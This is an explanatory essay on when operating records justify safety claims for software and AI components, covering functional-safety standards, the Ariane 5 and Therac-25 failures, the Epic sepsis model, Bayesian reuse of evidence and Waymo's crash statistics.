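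Part 3-1 of IEC's *Functional safety of electrical/electronic/programmable electronic safety-related systems* (2016) is a technical specification on reusing existing software in a safety function. Ladkin and Littlewood, who saw its proposed requirements before publication, report that the requirements referred back to Annex D. The third edition of IEC 61508 will revise the annex, and IEC promises new wording, explanations and examples on "proven in use". Voting on Part 1 closes on 13 November 2026, according to IEC's schedule, and The 61508 Association expects the new edition in early 2027 (*Standards Development*). The 2010 text applies until then.

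### Cars

ISO 26262 adapts IEC 61508 to road vehicles. Its Automotive Safety Integrity Levels (ASILs) run from A to D, with D the strictest. ISO's *Road vehicles — Functional safety* (2012), the standard's Part 10 guideline, explains that the level depends on how severe the harm could be, how often the dangerous situation arises and how well the driver could control it.

Part 8 sets out the proven-in-use argument. The manufacturer first defines the candidate, which is the existing part it wants to reuse, such as a window controller or a piece of its software. It then carries out a change analysis to identify every difference between the candidate in its old vehicles and in the new one, including differences in how and where the new vehicle will use it. The manufacturer has to deal with any difference that could affect safety before relying on the candidate's service record. Finally, it adds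 up the candidate's service hours and looks for incidents, which are reported failures that could have led to a breach of a safety goal.

ISO sells the standard instead of publishing it openly. The figures usually quoted from Part 8 for a record without incidents are 1.2 billion hours for ASIL D, 120 million for both C and B, and 12 million for A. They correspond to rates of one incident in a billion, 100 million and 10 million hours, at a confidence level of 70%. The hours are consistent with those rates, because demonstrating a rate at 70% confidence without any incidents takes ln(1/0.3), or about 1.2, times the average number of hours per incident.

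The 1.2 billion hours for ASIL D and the 3 billion hours for SIL 4 therefore correspond to the same failure rate at different levels of confidence. A component with exactly that failure rate would produce a clean enough record 30% of the time under the car standard and 5% of the time under Annex D. Only a part used in many cars could accumulate even 1.2 billion hours. A million cars, each driven for an hour a day, would take a little over three years.

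The first edition of ISO 26262 also exempted systems that were already on sale or in development when it appeared, and applied only to later modifications of them. The exemption required no count of operating hours or incidents. It was a practical way to introduce the standard and is not evidence that the older systems were safe.

### Aircraft

DO-178C sorts airborne software into levels according to the worst consequence of its failure. The level determines how much planning, reviewing and testing the developer has to do. No one has established how often software developed to a given level fails, so a safety engineer can't convert the level into a failure probability like the one used for a hydraulic pump. Some researchers have tried to predict failure rates from development data, such as the structure of the program or the rate at which testers find defects. The guidance rejects these methods,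 stating in a passage that Daniels and Tudor quote that the available ones "did not provide results in which confidence can be placed".

The guidance nevertheless lets applicants seek credit for product service history, a continuous period during which software runs in a known environment while someone records its failures. They can do this when the software already exists and its development evidence has gaps. Applicants must analyse the problems that occurred and show that they controlled the software's configuration, that problem reporting worked, that the earlier environment resembles the new one, and that the period was long enough for the software level. DO-178C doesn't specify how many hours are needed, so the applicant has to agree the number with the certification authority. A good history can replace some development evidence, but it isn't used as a failure probability in the aircraft's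 safety assessment.

Ladkin gives three reasons why many aerospace engineers avoid statistics from operating histories: records precise enough for the calculation mostly don't exist, the assumptions are impractically strict, and the reasoning is easy to misuse. He agrees with all three and says they also apply outside aerospace. There is nevertheless commercial pressure to use operating histories. According to Daniels and Tudor, the American and European standards bodies RTCA and EUROCAE have told a joint committee to write guidance on using off-the-shelf software, open-source software and service history in aircraft.

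### Medical devices

IEC 62304, the standard for medical-device software, uses the term "software of unknown provenance" (SOUP) for components whose development the manufacturer can't vouch for. The term covers generally available software that wasn't developed for the device, and older software without adequate development records. A language model that a device maker buys from another company would fit the first description.

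The manufacturer may use SOUP without reconstructing how its supplier developed it. It must record the exact version, specify what the component must do for the device and what it needs to run, and include the component in the device's risk analysis. If a failure of the component could contribute to harm, the manufacturer must check the supplier's published list of known faults in that version for any that could endanger a patient. It also needs a procedure for evaluating updates. Other users' experience is considered mainly through the fault list, and the standard sets no number of operating hours that would make these steps unnecessary.

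A clean record doesn't lower the software's safety class either, because manufacturers have to determine the class by assuming that the software will fail and considering the consequences. A 2015 amendment introduced the main concession to past use, which applies to software that is already legally on the market and predates the current version of the standard. Its manufacturer may review reports of incidents and near-incidents, compare the existing documents with what the standard requires, and write the missing ones only where they would reduce risk.

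### What the conditions mean for an AI component

All four standards require an operating history to come from an identified version in a known use, with some way of learning about problems. They differ mostly in how much operation they require, which only IEC 61508 and ISO 26262 express in hours. For AI components, the first three conditions are often harder to meet than the required amount of operation.

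Suppose a carmaker put a detector like SMIRK's into production and wanted to claim SIL 1 from its operating record. Annex D would require 3 million failure-free hours within SMIRK's narrow operating profile. If one in ten driving hours fell within that profile (an invented figure), the fleet would have to drive 30 million hours. The carmaker would also have to leave the detection threshold unchanged throughout and find out about late recognitions that did no harm because the driver braked first. Few drivers would report these.

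If the maker of a health advice service rents its language model, the supplier may replace the model before the service has accumulated enough consultations. Under Annex D, the maker could not then add together the periods before and after the replacement, however similar the answers looked.

### Field evidence in the standards for AI

The older standards also define failure in a way that suits AI components poorly. ISO 26262 covers hazards from malfunctions and excludes nominal performance, its term for how well a system works when nothing in it is broken. A detector can miss a pedestrian even when every part is working as designed. *The Missing Link to Safe AI Homologation* (Locherer, Kordovan and colleagues, 2026) attributes the difficulty to the lack of a specification that links each input to a correct output.

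Newer documents try to fill these gaps, and several are unfinished:

| Document | Subject | Status in early October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| UL 4600 | Autonomous vehicles and similar products | Published in 2020, third edition 2023 |
| ISO/PAS 8800 | AI in road vehicles | Published in December 2024 |
| ISO/IEC TR 5469 | AI and functional safety in general | Published in January 2024, for information only |
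| ISO/IEC TS 22440 | Successor to TR 5469, with requirements | In draft |
| ARP6983/ED-324 | Machine learning in aviation | Listed as in development in June 2026 |

Locherer and colleagues report that UL 4600, ISO/PAS 8800 and TR 5469 all call for an assurance argument, also called a safety case. A developer who follows them can't rely on a list of prescribed methods. Field evidence comes largely after release, through safety performance indicators. Each indicator is tied to a claim in the safety case, unlike an ordinary performance measure such as the share of people a detector finds. If an indicator crosses its threshold, the claim no longer holds, and the developer has to find the cause and, if necessary, change the system. Locherer and colleagues give the example of a threshold of five consecutive images in which a detector misses the same person.

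Such an indicator can expose a wrong assumption long before anyone could estimate a failure rate. If a detector missed 7% of pedestrians, the limit set for SMIRK, and the misses were independent, it would miss five in a row in only about one of every 600,000 five-image sequences. Two or three such sequences in the first month on the road would be strong evidence that the misses come in clusters. But another sensor, or someone reviewing the recordings, has to establish that a person was there, because the detector's own output doesn't show which people it missed. Without such a check, an indicator that shows no problem is weak evidence that there is none.

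ISO/PAS 8800 likewise provides for weaknesses that appear only in use. Hawkins (2025), in *Use case application of PD ISO/PAS 8800 for machine learning (ML) components*, applies it to a road-sign detector. The design objectives he lists include measures to limit the effect of shortcomings found in deployment, and developers must also set safety requirements for the operating phase. His example bases the case for the detector on its requirements, design, training data and tests, without using any earlier service record. A new detector has no such record, and the developers of a retrained one would have to justify using its predecessor's.

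ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems* (2024), the technical report TR 5469, describes risk factors and methods for three arrangements: AI performs the safety function, a conventional safety function guards equipment that AI controls, or engineers use AI to develop a safety function. The second matters for operating histories because the tables of hours make most sense for components like a simple conventional guard. The report's successor will turn this material into requirements. DIN's *Artificial intelligence*, the German standards institute's entry for Part 1, specifies that developers are to use Part 1 together with the existing functional-safety standards, so it won't replace their rules on past use. The comment period on Part 3, which contains worked examples, ended on 11 April 2026, according to ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety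 and AI systems*.

Aviation's machine-learning standard, ED-324, is late. A joint committee of SAE International and EUROCAE began work on it in 2019, and in August 2025 the two organizations were aiming to publish it in June 2026 (SAE International and EUROCAE, 2025). EUROCAE's *Open Consultation for ED-324* (2025) invited comments on the draft in August 2025 and described it as a process standard for development and certification approval. EUROCAE's *Annual Report 2025* (2026), published in June 2026, still listed ED-324 as under development.

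## When a good record misleads: new versions, new settings and uncounted harm

Engineering standards accept an operating history only when the component and its use have stayed the same and someone has recorded the failures. If any of these conditions is missing, a record can mislead even if every entry is accurate. Two well-documented examples are the software in a rocket and the software in a radiation therapy machine, both reused from earlier products that worked well.

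### Ariane 5

The European rocket Ariane 5 broke up and exploded about 40 seconds into its first flight, on 4 June 1996. The Ariane 501 Inquiry Board's *Ariane 5 Flight 501 Failure* (1996) traces the loss to the inertial reference system, which measures the rocket's orientation and motion. The system and its software were practically the same as on Ariane 4, where this type of failure had never happened.

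The fault was in a function that aligns the unit's sensors before launch. Its results mean nothing after lift-off, but on earlier Ariane rockets it kept running for about the first 40 seconds of flight. This let the launch team resume a countdown halted in its last seconds without repeating the alignment, which took 45 minutes or more. The team had used the feature once, in 1989. Ariane 5 had a different launch sequence and didn't need the feature, but the engineers kept it. The Board presumed they thought it unwise to change software that worked well on Ariane 4.

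One number this function calculated depended on the rocket's horizontal velocity. The software converted that number to a 16-bit integer, which cannot exceed 32,767. Engineers had identified seven variables for which such a conversion could fail. They protected four and left three unprotected to limit the computer's workload, reasoning that those three were physically limited or had a large safety margin. They were right for Ariane 4, but Ariane 5 built up horizontal velocity five times as fast, and the number became too large about 30 seconds after lift-off. The unit shut down, as its specification required after any software error. The backup unit ran the same software and had failed a fraction of a second earlier. The main computer then read the failed unit's diagnostic output as flight data and swivelled the engine nozzles to correct a deviation that had not occurred.

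More flights of Ariane 4 would never have revealed this fault, because the number could not reach the limit on that rocket's trajectory. The 3.0/t rule would have given a correct bound for Ariane 4 but no information about Ariane 5. Daniels and Tudor cite the accident as an example of the effect of a small change in the operating profile. The change was in fact large, at fivefold, but nobody compared the Ariane 5 trajectory with what the software could handle, because the partners had agreed to leave that trajectory out of the unit's specification.

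A ground test with simulated flight signals would have exposed the fault. The project team had planned to include the real unit in their full flight simulations, but dropped the plan in 1992, partly because they considered the unit already fully qualified. After the accident, engineers ran the software with the actual trajectory and reproduced the failure.

### Therac-25

The Therac-25 was a radiation therapy machine made by Atomic Energy of Canada Limited (AECL). Between June 1985 and January 1987 it gave massive overdoses to six patients, at least two of whom died of their injuries. *An Investigation of the Therac-25 Accidents* (Leveson and Turner, 1993) reconstructs the accidents from lawsuits and government files.

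AECL had helped build two earlier machines, the Therac-6 and the Therac-20. Both were older designs with a computer added for convenience, and both kept their hardware interlocks, devices that block the beam when something is wrong. In the Therac-25, AECL moved much of this protection into software and reused routines from both earlier machines.

Two of the overdoses happened at a clinic in Tyler, Texas. The machine could treat patients with X-rays or directly with electrons. X-ray treatment needs an electron beam about 100 times as strong, because the equipment that turns the beam into an even X-ray field absorbs most of it. At Tyler, the operator typed "x" for X-ray, noticed the mistake, changed it to "e" for electrons and quickly finished. The software took about eight seconds to set the machine's magnets, and it stopped checking for changes after the first magnet. It therefore kept the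 X-ray beam settings, while another part of the program moved the equipment into position for electrons. Simulations of the first Tyler accident gave possible doses of 16,500 to 25,000 rads, compared with the 180 rads the doctor had prescribed.

The Tyler clinic had treated more than 500 patients with the machine over two years before this happened. By the 3.0/t rule, 500 patients without an overdose support an upper bound of only one overdose in 167 patients. If each patient came 20 times (an invented figure), the bound would be one in about 3,300 sessions, which would not rule out a fault that needs a typing mistake and a fast correction. The operator had also become quicker with experience, and the clinic's physicist later found that the fault appeared only when the editing was fast, so the operating profile had shifted towards the dangerous case although nobody had changed the machine.

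The Therac-20 had the same fault. At the University of Chicago, a Therac-20 blew fuses and tripped breakers up to three times a week when new students used it, then ran for months without trouble. After the Tyler accidents, the university's physicist found that certain editing sequences were responsible. The software had been failing all along, but hardware protective circuits had kept the beam off. A log of blown fuses would have shown these frequent failures, which a record of injuries would have missed.

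AECL's 1983 safety analysis of the Therac-25 left out remaining software errors on the ground that testing and field use had reduced them. It put the probability that the computer would select the wrong energy at 10⁻¹¹, without justifying the figure. AECL later said the software had been tested for 2,700 hours, then explained when users asked that this meant 2,700 hours of use. Even if nothing had gone wrong in that time, the 95% upper bound on the failure rate would have been one failure per 900 hours.

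Most computer-related accidents come from requirements that omit or mishandle some condition, according to Leveson and Turner, who consider coding errors an unusual cause. The specification for the Ariane 5 unit had a requirements error of this kind. An earlier product's record is weak evidence against such errors, because that product may never have encountered the omitted condition.

### What changes in an AI component

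When engineers change conventional code, they can compare the two versions and trace which functions the change affects. Retraining a neural network can change its response to any input, including inputs the old version handled well, and engineers can't identify the affected situations by comparing the two sets of weights. Fine-tuning, which trains an existing model further on a smaller set of examples, creates the same problem. Developers can run both versions on the same tests, but those tests cover only the situations that somebody collected.

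A change of settings can matter as much as retraining. In *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software*, Salako and Muhammad (2026) warn that further training or a new decision threshold can change a component's failure rates. They restrict their results to the period between such changes. A language model's settings include the developer's standing instructions, which precede each conversation, and the documents and tools available to the model. The clinical study described earlier showed how much changing the source of documents can raise the error rate.

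Giving a model new tools or more autonomy can also repeat the Therac-25 mistake. Suppose a model drafts replies to patients, a nurse corrects them before sending, and no patient comes to harm in a year. If the company then lets the model reply directly, that year without harm is as misleading as the Therac-20's injury record, because the nurse caught the model's errors just as hardware interlocks caught the Therac-20's. The company needs the record of the nurse's corrections, which shows how often the model failed.

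The inputs can change even when the developer changes nothing, as when new vehicles appear on the road or users learn to phrase their questions differently. If performance declines as a result, a long good record makes the decline hard to see. The traffic cone detector used in *A Subjective Logic-based method for runtime confidence updates in safety arguments* (Herd, Heinemann and colleagues, 2026) found 2,334 of 2,440 cones in tests, or 95.7%. If it then missed 30 of the next 100 (an invented figure), the combined rate would fall only to 94.6%.

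Herd, Heinemann and colleagues therefore use a rule that raises confidence slowly while a safety indicator stays within its limit and cuts it immediately when the indicator crosses the limit. This deliberately differs from ordinary Bayesian updating, in which a few bad results hardly affect a large total. The drawback is that the size of the penalty is a design choice, so the resulting number reflects how cautious the designers chose to be and isn't an estimate of how often the detector fails.

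### Partial credit for an old record

Discarding an old record after every change would waste evidence. If a car has driven through a winter in one city without failing, its owners have some reason to trust it there in summer. In *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes*, Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Khastgir and Zhao (2026) propose a way to calculate how much trust the old record justifies. Their method applies conservative Bayesian inference, with its least favourable prior, to two driving records at once.

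In their example, the assessor wants to claim that the car fails in at most one summer scenario in 1,000, where a scenario is a short sequence of events in traffic. Before looking at the driving record, the assessor states three beliefs:

- an 80% probability that the winter failure rate is at most one in 10,000
- an 80% probability that the summer failure rate is at most one in 10,000
- a 90% probability that the summer rate is no higher than the winter rate

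The last of these, the "no worse than before" constraint, connects the two records. Data on weather, light and traffic can support it. In the example, adverse scenarios make up 14% of winter driving and 9% of summer driving.

Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues then suppose that the car completes 200 summer scenarios without a failure. They calculate that the assessor's confidence in the claim is 84.4% with no winter driving and about 89.9% with 1,000 failure-free winter scenarios. They report that the 1,000 winter scenarios replace about 120 summer ones, and that further winter driving adds less and less.

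The credit is small because of the 10% doubt about whether summer is worse. In the least favourable case, the car never fails in winter but fails slightly more than once in 1,000 scenarios in summer. Only summer driving can provide evidence against that case, no matter how much winter driving the car does.

The two confidence figures appear to be too high. Without winter driving, the two-point prior from the earlier discussion of autonomous cars fits all three beliefs and gives 82.7%, not 84.4%. With 1,000 winter scenarios, there is a prior that fits the beliefs and gives 84.7%, not 89.9%. It assigns these probabilities:

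| Probability | Winter failure rate | Summer failure rate |
|---|---|---|
| 70% | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 10,000 |
| 10% | zero | just over 1 in 1,000 |
| 10% | just over 1 in 1,000 | just over 1 in 1,000 |
| 10% | every scenario | 1 in 10,000 |

A conservative method should never report more confidence than any permitted prior gives. Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues omit the proof of their theorem for brevity, so the source of the difference is unclear. With the lower figures, 1,000 winter scenarios replace about 160 summer ones, so the ratio stays roughly the same.

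Justifying the 90% is harder, because the assessor has to decide which conditions count as adverse and may leave out the one that matters. In summer, for example, fewer roads are wet, but more children may be playing in the street. Ariane 5's engineers could have compared wind, temperature and vibration on the two rockets and found nothing to worry about.

The method also assumes that the car doesn't change, and leaves software updates to later work. Earlier papers that Salako and Muhammad review deal with cars that change, but they also start from a prior belief, for example that the change was an improvement. The developer of a retrained network still needs to show that the retraining was an improvement.

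### Separate estimates for each situation

A change of setting is easier to handle if the old record shows how the component performed in each kind of situation. Herd, Kelly and Trapp (2026), in *CUBICS*, divide a component's operating profile by conditions such as weather and time of day, and keep a separate estimate for each combination. They intend the method for data from "shadow mode", in which a component runs in a vehicle without controlling it, but their main test used an object detector and a public collection of driving images labelled for weather and light.

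| Situation | People found | People missed | Estimated chance of finding a person |
|---|---|---|---|
| All images | 16,101 | 8,549 | 65% |
| Clear, daytime | 2,758 | 1,484 | 65% |
| Rainy, night | 218 | 157 | 58% |
| Foggy, dawn or dusk | 5 | 17 | 25% |

The estimates add one imaginary success and one imaginary failure to each row, so 5 out of 22 becomes 25% instead of 23%. The overall figure of 65% doesn't reflect the trouble in fog because there are too few foggy images to affect it. With only 22 people, an ordinary 95% confidence interval runs from 8% to 45%, which is still well below 65%, but the true uncertainty is larger if those people appear in only a few photographs.

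With separate estimates, an engineer can recalculate the overall rate for a new place. Suppose foggy dawns and dusks account for 1% of encounters in one city and 20% in another, and the rest happen on clear days. The chance of finding a person would be about 65% in the first city and 57% in the second. The engineer could also keep the car off the road in fog until more data are available.

Dividing the record by situation leaves less evidence for each one. If a limit of one failure in 1,000 has to hold separately in eight situations (every combination of rain or dry, windy or calm, and day or night), each needs its own 3,000 failure-free encounters, or 24,000 in total, and the rare situations will take longest to reach that number. Labelling mistakes also distort results more where data are scarce. When Herd and colleagues deliberately moved some clear-day results into the foggy record, even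 a small number made the detector look noticeably better in fog.

The method also assumes the failure rate is roughly constant within each situation, so it helps only with conditions that somebody thought to record. For example, a table of Ariane 4 flights by wind and temperature would not have included horizontal velocity.

Conditions also tend to persist, so a very long run without a failure may simply mean that the component spent a long time in easy conditions. Salako and Muhammad calculated how this affects an assessor who has some doubt that successive decisions are independent. As the failure-free record grows, the lowest confidence in the component that the assessor's beliefs allow first rises and then falls towards zero.

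### Logs that leave out the type of failure

Many operating records give the number of failures but not the type of each. Salako and Muhammad examine how this omission affects a safety claim. Their example is a monitor in an autonomous car that checks each planned movement and either allows it or intervenes. The monitor can fail by intervening when the plan was safe (a false alarm) or by allowing a dangerous plan (a miss).

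Salako and Muhammad show that conservative Bayesian inference may not give a result on the safe side when the assessor knows only that a failure occurred, not which type it was. Their assessor is initially 90% confident that the monitor fails in no more than about one decision in nine billion, and assumes that neither type of failure can be rarer than one in 10¹⁵. Knowing the type makes no difference until a failure occurs.

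Suppose the monitor then fails once, after about 900 billion correct decisions. To return to 95% confidence, the assessor needs roughly another 10 billion correct decisions if the log doesn't show the type, but about 10 trillion if it does.

More evidence may be needed to show that a monitor is safe when its log records the type of each failure than when it records only "failure". A sceptic can suppose that a good monitor makes nearly all its rare errors as false alarms, and misses a danger only once in 10¹⁵ decisions. A recorded miss is then strong evidence that the monitor isn't good. If the log records only "failure", the event may have been one of the expected false alarms, so it counts for much less. Caution in the later calculation can't make up for this missing detail.

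If the assessor doesn't assume a minimum rate for each type of error, the result is more extreme. The sceptic can then suppose that a good monitor never makes one type of error, and after a single error of that type, no amount of further success restores any confidence. The thousandfold gap depends heavily on the one-in-10¹⁵ minimum, an illustrative figure that no test could measure, so the size of the effect in practice is uncertain, but its direction follows from the method. To allow for this, an assessor who knows of two failures but not their types should repeat the calculation for two misses, two false alarms and one of each, and use the lowest answer.

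Recording the type is hard because somebody has to establish what the right decision was. Later data show whether a movement the monitor allowed was safe, but when the monitor brakes, the car never makes the movement, and a safe outcome does not show that braking was necessary. The assessor has to reconstruct what would have happened, usually in a simulation, and the label is then only as reliable as the simulation. Salako and Muhammad exclude uncertain labels from their calculation.

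### The Epic sepsis model

A component can also become widely used before anyone has checked it for failures. Epic, a US supplier of electronic health records, offers hospitals a model that predicts sepsis, a life-threatening response to infection. By 2021, hundreds of US hospitals were using it. That year, in *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model in Hospitalized Patients*, Wong, Otles and colleagues noted that nobody had adequately evaluated whether the model could identify patients with sepsis.

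Wong and colleagues looked back at 38,455 hospital stays by 27,697 patients at the University of Michigan's hospital between December 2018 and October 2019. They used clinical criteria and diagnosis codes to identify sepsis in 2,552 stays (7%), then compared these results with the scores the model had given. In randomly chosen pairs of one stay with sepsis and one without, the model gave the sepsis stay the higher score 63% of the time. Chance would give 50%, and Epic had reported 76% to 83%.

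At an alert threshold within the range Epic recommended, the model would have flagged 6,971 hospital stays, 18% of the total. Only 843 of these (12%) involved sepsis, and the model would have missed the other 1,709 cases, two-thirds of all sepsis cases. It would have flagged 183 patients with sepsis who had not received antibiotics promptly, the group for whom an alert could have made the most difference.

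Epic objected that the study omitted the tuning a hospital should do before using the model. A different threshold would trade missed cases against false alerts, but it wouldn't change the 63%. The study measured accuracy, so it doesn't show that the model harmed anyone. It also covered only one hospital, and the model may have performed better or worse elsewhere.

The number of hospitals that had installed the model could not have shown how often it missed sepsis. When the model misses a case, the patient's record looks much as it would have without the model, so nobody has an incident to report. The failures became visible only when Wong and colleagues independently determined who had sepsis and checked every hospital stay, including those without an alert.

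### Harm that nobody counts

The Therac-25 injuries were severe, but the people involved repeatedly failed to connect them with the machine. During the first accident at Tyler, the display showed that the patient had received only 6 of the 202 units prescribed, so the operator started the beam again. A log of the machine's readings would have recorded an underdose. The doctor who examined the patient suspected an electric shock. At a clinic in Yakima, Washington, staff investigated whether a patient's striped burn had come from her heating pad.

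AECL's claims about the record then made later cases harder to recognise. After an accident in Ontario, the company suspected a faulty switch. It changed how the machine's switches and software checked the position of the equipment in the beam, and told hospitals that these changes had made the machine safer by at least five orders of magnitude. The Yakima staff later said this claim was why they had not suspected the machine. When they asked AECL about the burn, the company replied that an overdose was impossible and that there had apparently been no similar cases, although it had already investigated the Ontario accident. Unexplained injuries went uncounted partly because the machine supposedly had a clean record.

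US law at the time required manufacturers, but not hospitals, to report injuries from medical devices. Leveson and Turner cite a study by the US government's audit office, which found that the Food and Drug Administration learned of fewer than 1% of the deaths, serious injuries and equipment malfunctions in hospitals. At that reporting rate, a record with no reported incidents must cover at least a hundred times as much use to support the same claim as it would if every incident were reported. An assessor who doesn't know the reporting rate can't use such a record to calculate an upper bound on the incident rate.

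Some harm also appears long after the event. The tissue damage in the Yakima patient developed six to eight months after her overdose, and the hospital attributed it to the machine only after the machine had injured a second patient more than a year later. A three-month follow-up would have recorded only a skin reaction of unknown cause. Delayed harm is a further problem for AI components when developers replace versions often. If a chatbot wrongly reassures someone about a symptom and the illness becomes obvious a year later, the version that gave the advice may no longer exist, and its successor will have a clean record because it is new.

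Even a complete list of injuries doesn't give a failure rate unless we also know how much the system was used. AECL installed eleven Therac-25s, and six patients received overdoses, but the risk per session depends on how many sessions all eleven machines delivered. Complaint totals for AI services have the same weakness. If one health chatbot has ten complaints and another has two, the first may be safer if it has a hundred times as many users. It may also have more complaints because its users can report problems more easily.

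The denominator of a failure rate also has to match the claim. A company can easily count all its chatbot's conversations, but a claim about people with emergencies needs the number of conversations in which the user had one. If one conversation in 500 meets that condition (an invented figure), a million conversations include only 2,000 that count. Even with no failures, it would take 3,000 to support a limit of one failure in 1,000.

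A smaller record with complete follow-up can therefore support a stronger claim than a much larger one without it. If a company contacted 3,000 randomly chosen users who had an emergency, and established that the chatbot had not led any of them to delay care, it could support that limit at 95% confidence, which it could not do with ten million conversations and no complaints.

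## What driverless-car mileage has and has not shown

Driverless taxis probably have the fullest operating history of any AI system whose failures can kill. Waymo, Alphabet's driverless-car company, had driven 271.3 million miles with nobody at the wheel by the end of June 2026, the latest total available in late November. A federal order requires Waymo to report its crashes, and the company voluntarily publishes its mileage, so anyone can calculate a crash rate.

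### The 275-million-mile estimate

*Driving to Safety*, a 2016 report by Kalra and Paddock for the US research institute RAND, calculated how far driverless cars would have to drive to show that their death rate was no higher than that of human drivers. It used the human rate given earlier, 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles, and reached the same answer of 275 million miles without a death. Google's test fleet had driven about 1.3 million miles at the time. A hundred test cars averaging 25 miles per hour, day and night, would take about 12.5 years to drive 275 million miles.

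The 275 million miles is a minimum because it assumes no deaths. If the cars' death rate were close to the human one, measuring it to within 20% would take 8.8 billion miles, because a developer would need to observe 96 deaths. Kalra and Paddock concluded that test-driving alone could not demonstrate a low death rate before cars went on sale. Injuries are much easier to study. Human drivers had 77 reported injuries per 100 million miles, so fewer than 4 million injury-free miles would support the same claim about injuries that 275 million death-free miles would support about deaths.

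Waymo's total mileage is now within 2% of RAND's figure, but Waymo's cars drove almost all of those miles after the company began carrying passengers, and people have died in crashes involving its cars.

### How Waymo compares its cars with human drivers

Waymo publishes its results and methods on a page called Safety Impact. It takes its own crash data from the reports it files with the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US vehicle safety regulator. The human benchmark comes from police crash records and official mileage estimates for the counties where Waymo operates, and it covers passenger vehicles and excludes freeways.

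The comparison with human drivers depends heavily on the city used as the benchmark. Human drivers in San Francisco have 6.71 injury crashes per million miles, compared with 1.95 in Phoenix. Waymo's rate in San Francisco is 0.67, which is 90% below the local benchmark but only 66% below the Phoenix one. Waymo therefore weights the human figures by how much its cars drive in each part of a city. Crashes are more frequent late at night, but Waymo can't adjust for the time of day because the official mileage estimates are annual averages.

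Comparisons with human drivers also have to use the same unit. When two human drivers collide, the police record one crash involving two vehicles. In 2022, American police recorded 1.9 crashes and 3.3 crashed vehicles per million miles. Waymo counts each of its own vehicles that crashes, so the rate of crashed vehicles is the right kind of benchmark. Using the rate of crashes instead would understate the human rate by more than 40%.

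NHTSA estimates that 32% of injury crashes are never reported to the police, so Waymo multiplies the injury crash rate for human drivers by about 1.47 to account for them. With this correction, Waymo's cars have 82% fewer injury crashes than human drivers. Without it, the reduction would be about 74%. Waymo makes no such correction for serious injuries or airbag deployments, so those comparisons may understate its advantage.

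Waymo also leaves out crashes in which nothing touched its vehicle, because the police records used for the human comparison don't count untouched vehicles either. This can hide harm that a driverless car causes by stopping in a bad place. Understanding AI's *Human drivers keep crashing into Waymos* (2026) describes a case from October 2025, when a routing error sent a Waymo onto a freeway it wasn't cleared to use, where it stopped in the right-hand lane. An SUV that steered around it hit a pickup truck, which crashed through a railing and fell more than 15 feet. Because nothing touched the Waymo, this crash would not count even if it had happened on a surface street. Neither set of records shows whether human drivers cause such crashes as often.

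### Results by severity

| Outcome | Waymo, per million miles | Human benchmark, per million miles | Waymo's crashes (number expected at the human rate) | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | 3 (58) | 95% |
| Airbag deployment in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | 80 (437) | 82% |
| Any reported injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | 183 (1,024) | 82% |

The crash counts are calculated from the percentages and differences that Waymo publishes. The company calculates 95% confidence intervals with the Poisson model described earlier. The human data cover billions of miles, so almost all the uncertainty comes from Waymo's small crash counts. Three serious crashes are compatible with a true reduction of about 85% to 99%.

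Waymo needs a police report to put a crash in the most severe category, and marks the case "unknown" if it can't get one. Even if six serious crashes were left out this way, the reduction would still be 84%.

Waymo's advantage over human drivers varies widely by type of crash. Its cars had 15 injury crashes with other vehicles at intersections, while human drivers would have had 404. They had 7 injury crashes with pedestrians instead of 93. Front-to-rear injury crashes fell by only 48%, to 88 instead of 169. These crashes make up nearly half of all Waymo's injury crashes.

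Understanding AI reviewed 78 Waymo crashes from August 2025 to March 2026 that caused an injury or set off an airbag. In 48 of them, another vehicle hit the Waymo from behind, usually while it was stopped. The reviewers found only one in which a moving Waymo hit someone and might have been partly to blame. That car struck a child near a school in Santa Monica after braking from 17 to 6 miles per hour. The speed was legal, but children were arriving at school and a more cautious driver might have gone slower. The review relies on Waymo's own crash descriptions.

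### Reviewed studies and company updates

Waymo's researchers have published two comparisons of this kind in the peer-reviewed journal *Traffic Injury Prevention*. The first covered 7.1 million miles and, according to *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026), found 80% fewer injury crashes and 55% fewer police-reported crashes. The second covered 56.7 million miles, divided the crashes into eleven types, and found the largest reduction at intersections.

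Those 56.7 million miles are about a fifth of the current total. The later figures come from company updates, which apply the reviewed method to new data. Waymo reported 92% fewer serious-injury crashes in its March 2026 update, 94% fewer in its June update and 95% fewer in the data to the end of June.

Insurance claims offer a check independent of the crash reports. The reinsurer Swiss Re, working with Waymo, compared liability claims over 25.3 million miles. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) summarises the result as 88% fewer claims for property damage and 92% fewer for bodily injury.

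The main independent study comes from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by American car insurers. Its researchers used crash reports from 2021 to 2024, when Waymo drove about 50 million driverless miles. Waymo accounted for unreported human crashes by raising the human figure. The IIHS researchers instead removed the driverless crashes that an ordinary person would probably not have reported to the police, which left 64.

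According to IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), Waymo's cars had 68% fewer crashes per mile than human drivers and 81% fewer injury crashes. The second figure is close to Waymo's 82%, although IIHS covered an earlier period and used a different method. For all crashes, Waymo's cars had 76% fewer in Phoenix and 35% fewer in San Francisco, but 4% more in Austin, where Waymo had driven little. IIHS had to judge which crashes a person would have reported, and another team might have judged differently.

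### What the mileage can show about deaths

Waymo doesn't publish a separate comparison of fatal crashes, because it says it hasn't driven enough miles for one. A Texas law firm's page, Reyes (2026), in *Has a Waymo Car Ever Caused a Fatal Accident?*, counts three fatal crashes involving Waymo vehicles up to August 2026 and notes that nobody has proved what caused them. Three reported crashes fit that count:

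- In January 2025, a Tesla travelling at about 95 miles per hour hit a line of stopped cars in San Francisco, including an empty Waymo, and killed a man. This account comes from an anonymous incident tracker, Humanoid Liability.
- In September 2025, a motorcyclist ran into the back of a Waymo that was turning into a car park. The impact threw him into the path of another car, as Understanding AI reports.
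- In August 2026, a car in Dallas hit a man and threw him into a Waymo in the opposite lane, according to CBS News' *Man dies after being hit by car, causing him to hit Waymo* (2026).

In each account, another road user started the sequence of events. That counts in Waymo's favour, but the deaths should still be counted, because the human death rate also includes crashes the driver did nothing to cause.

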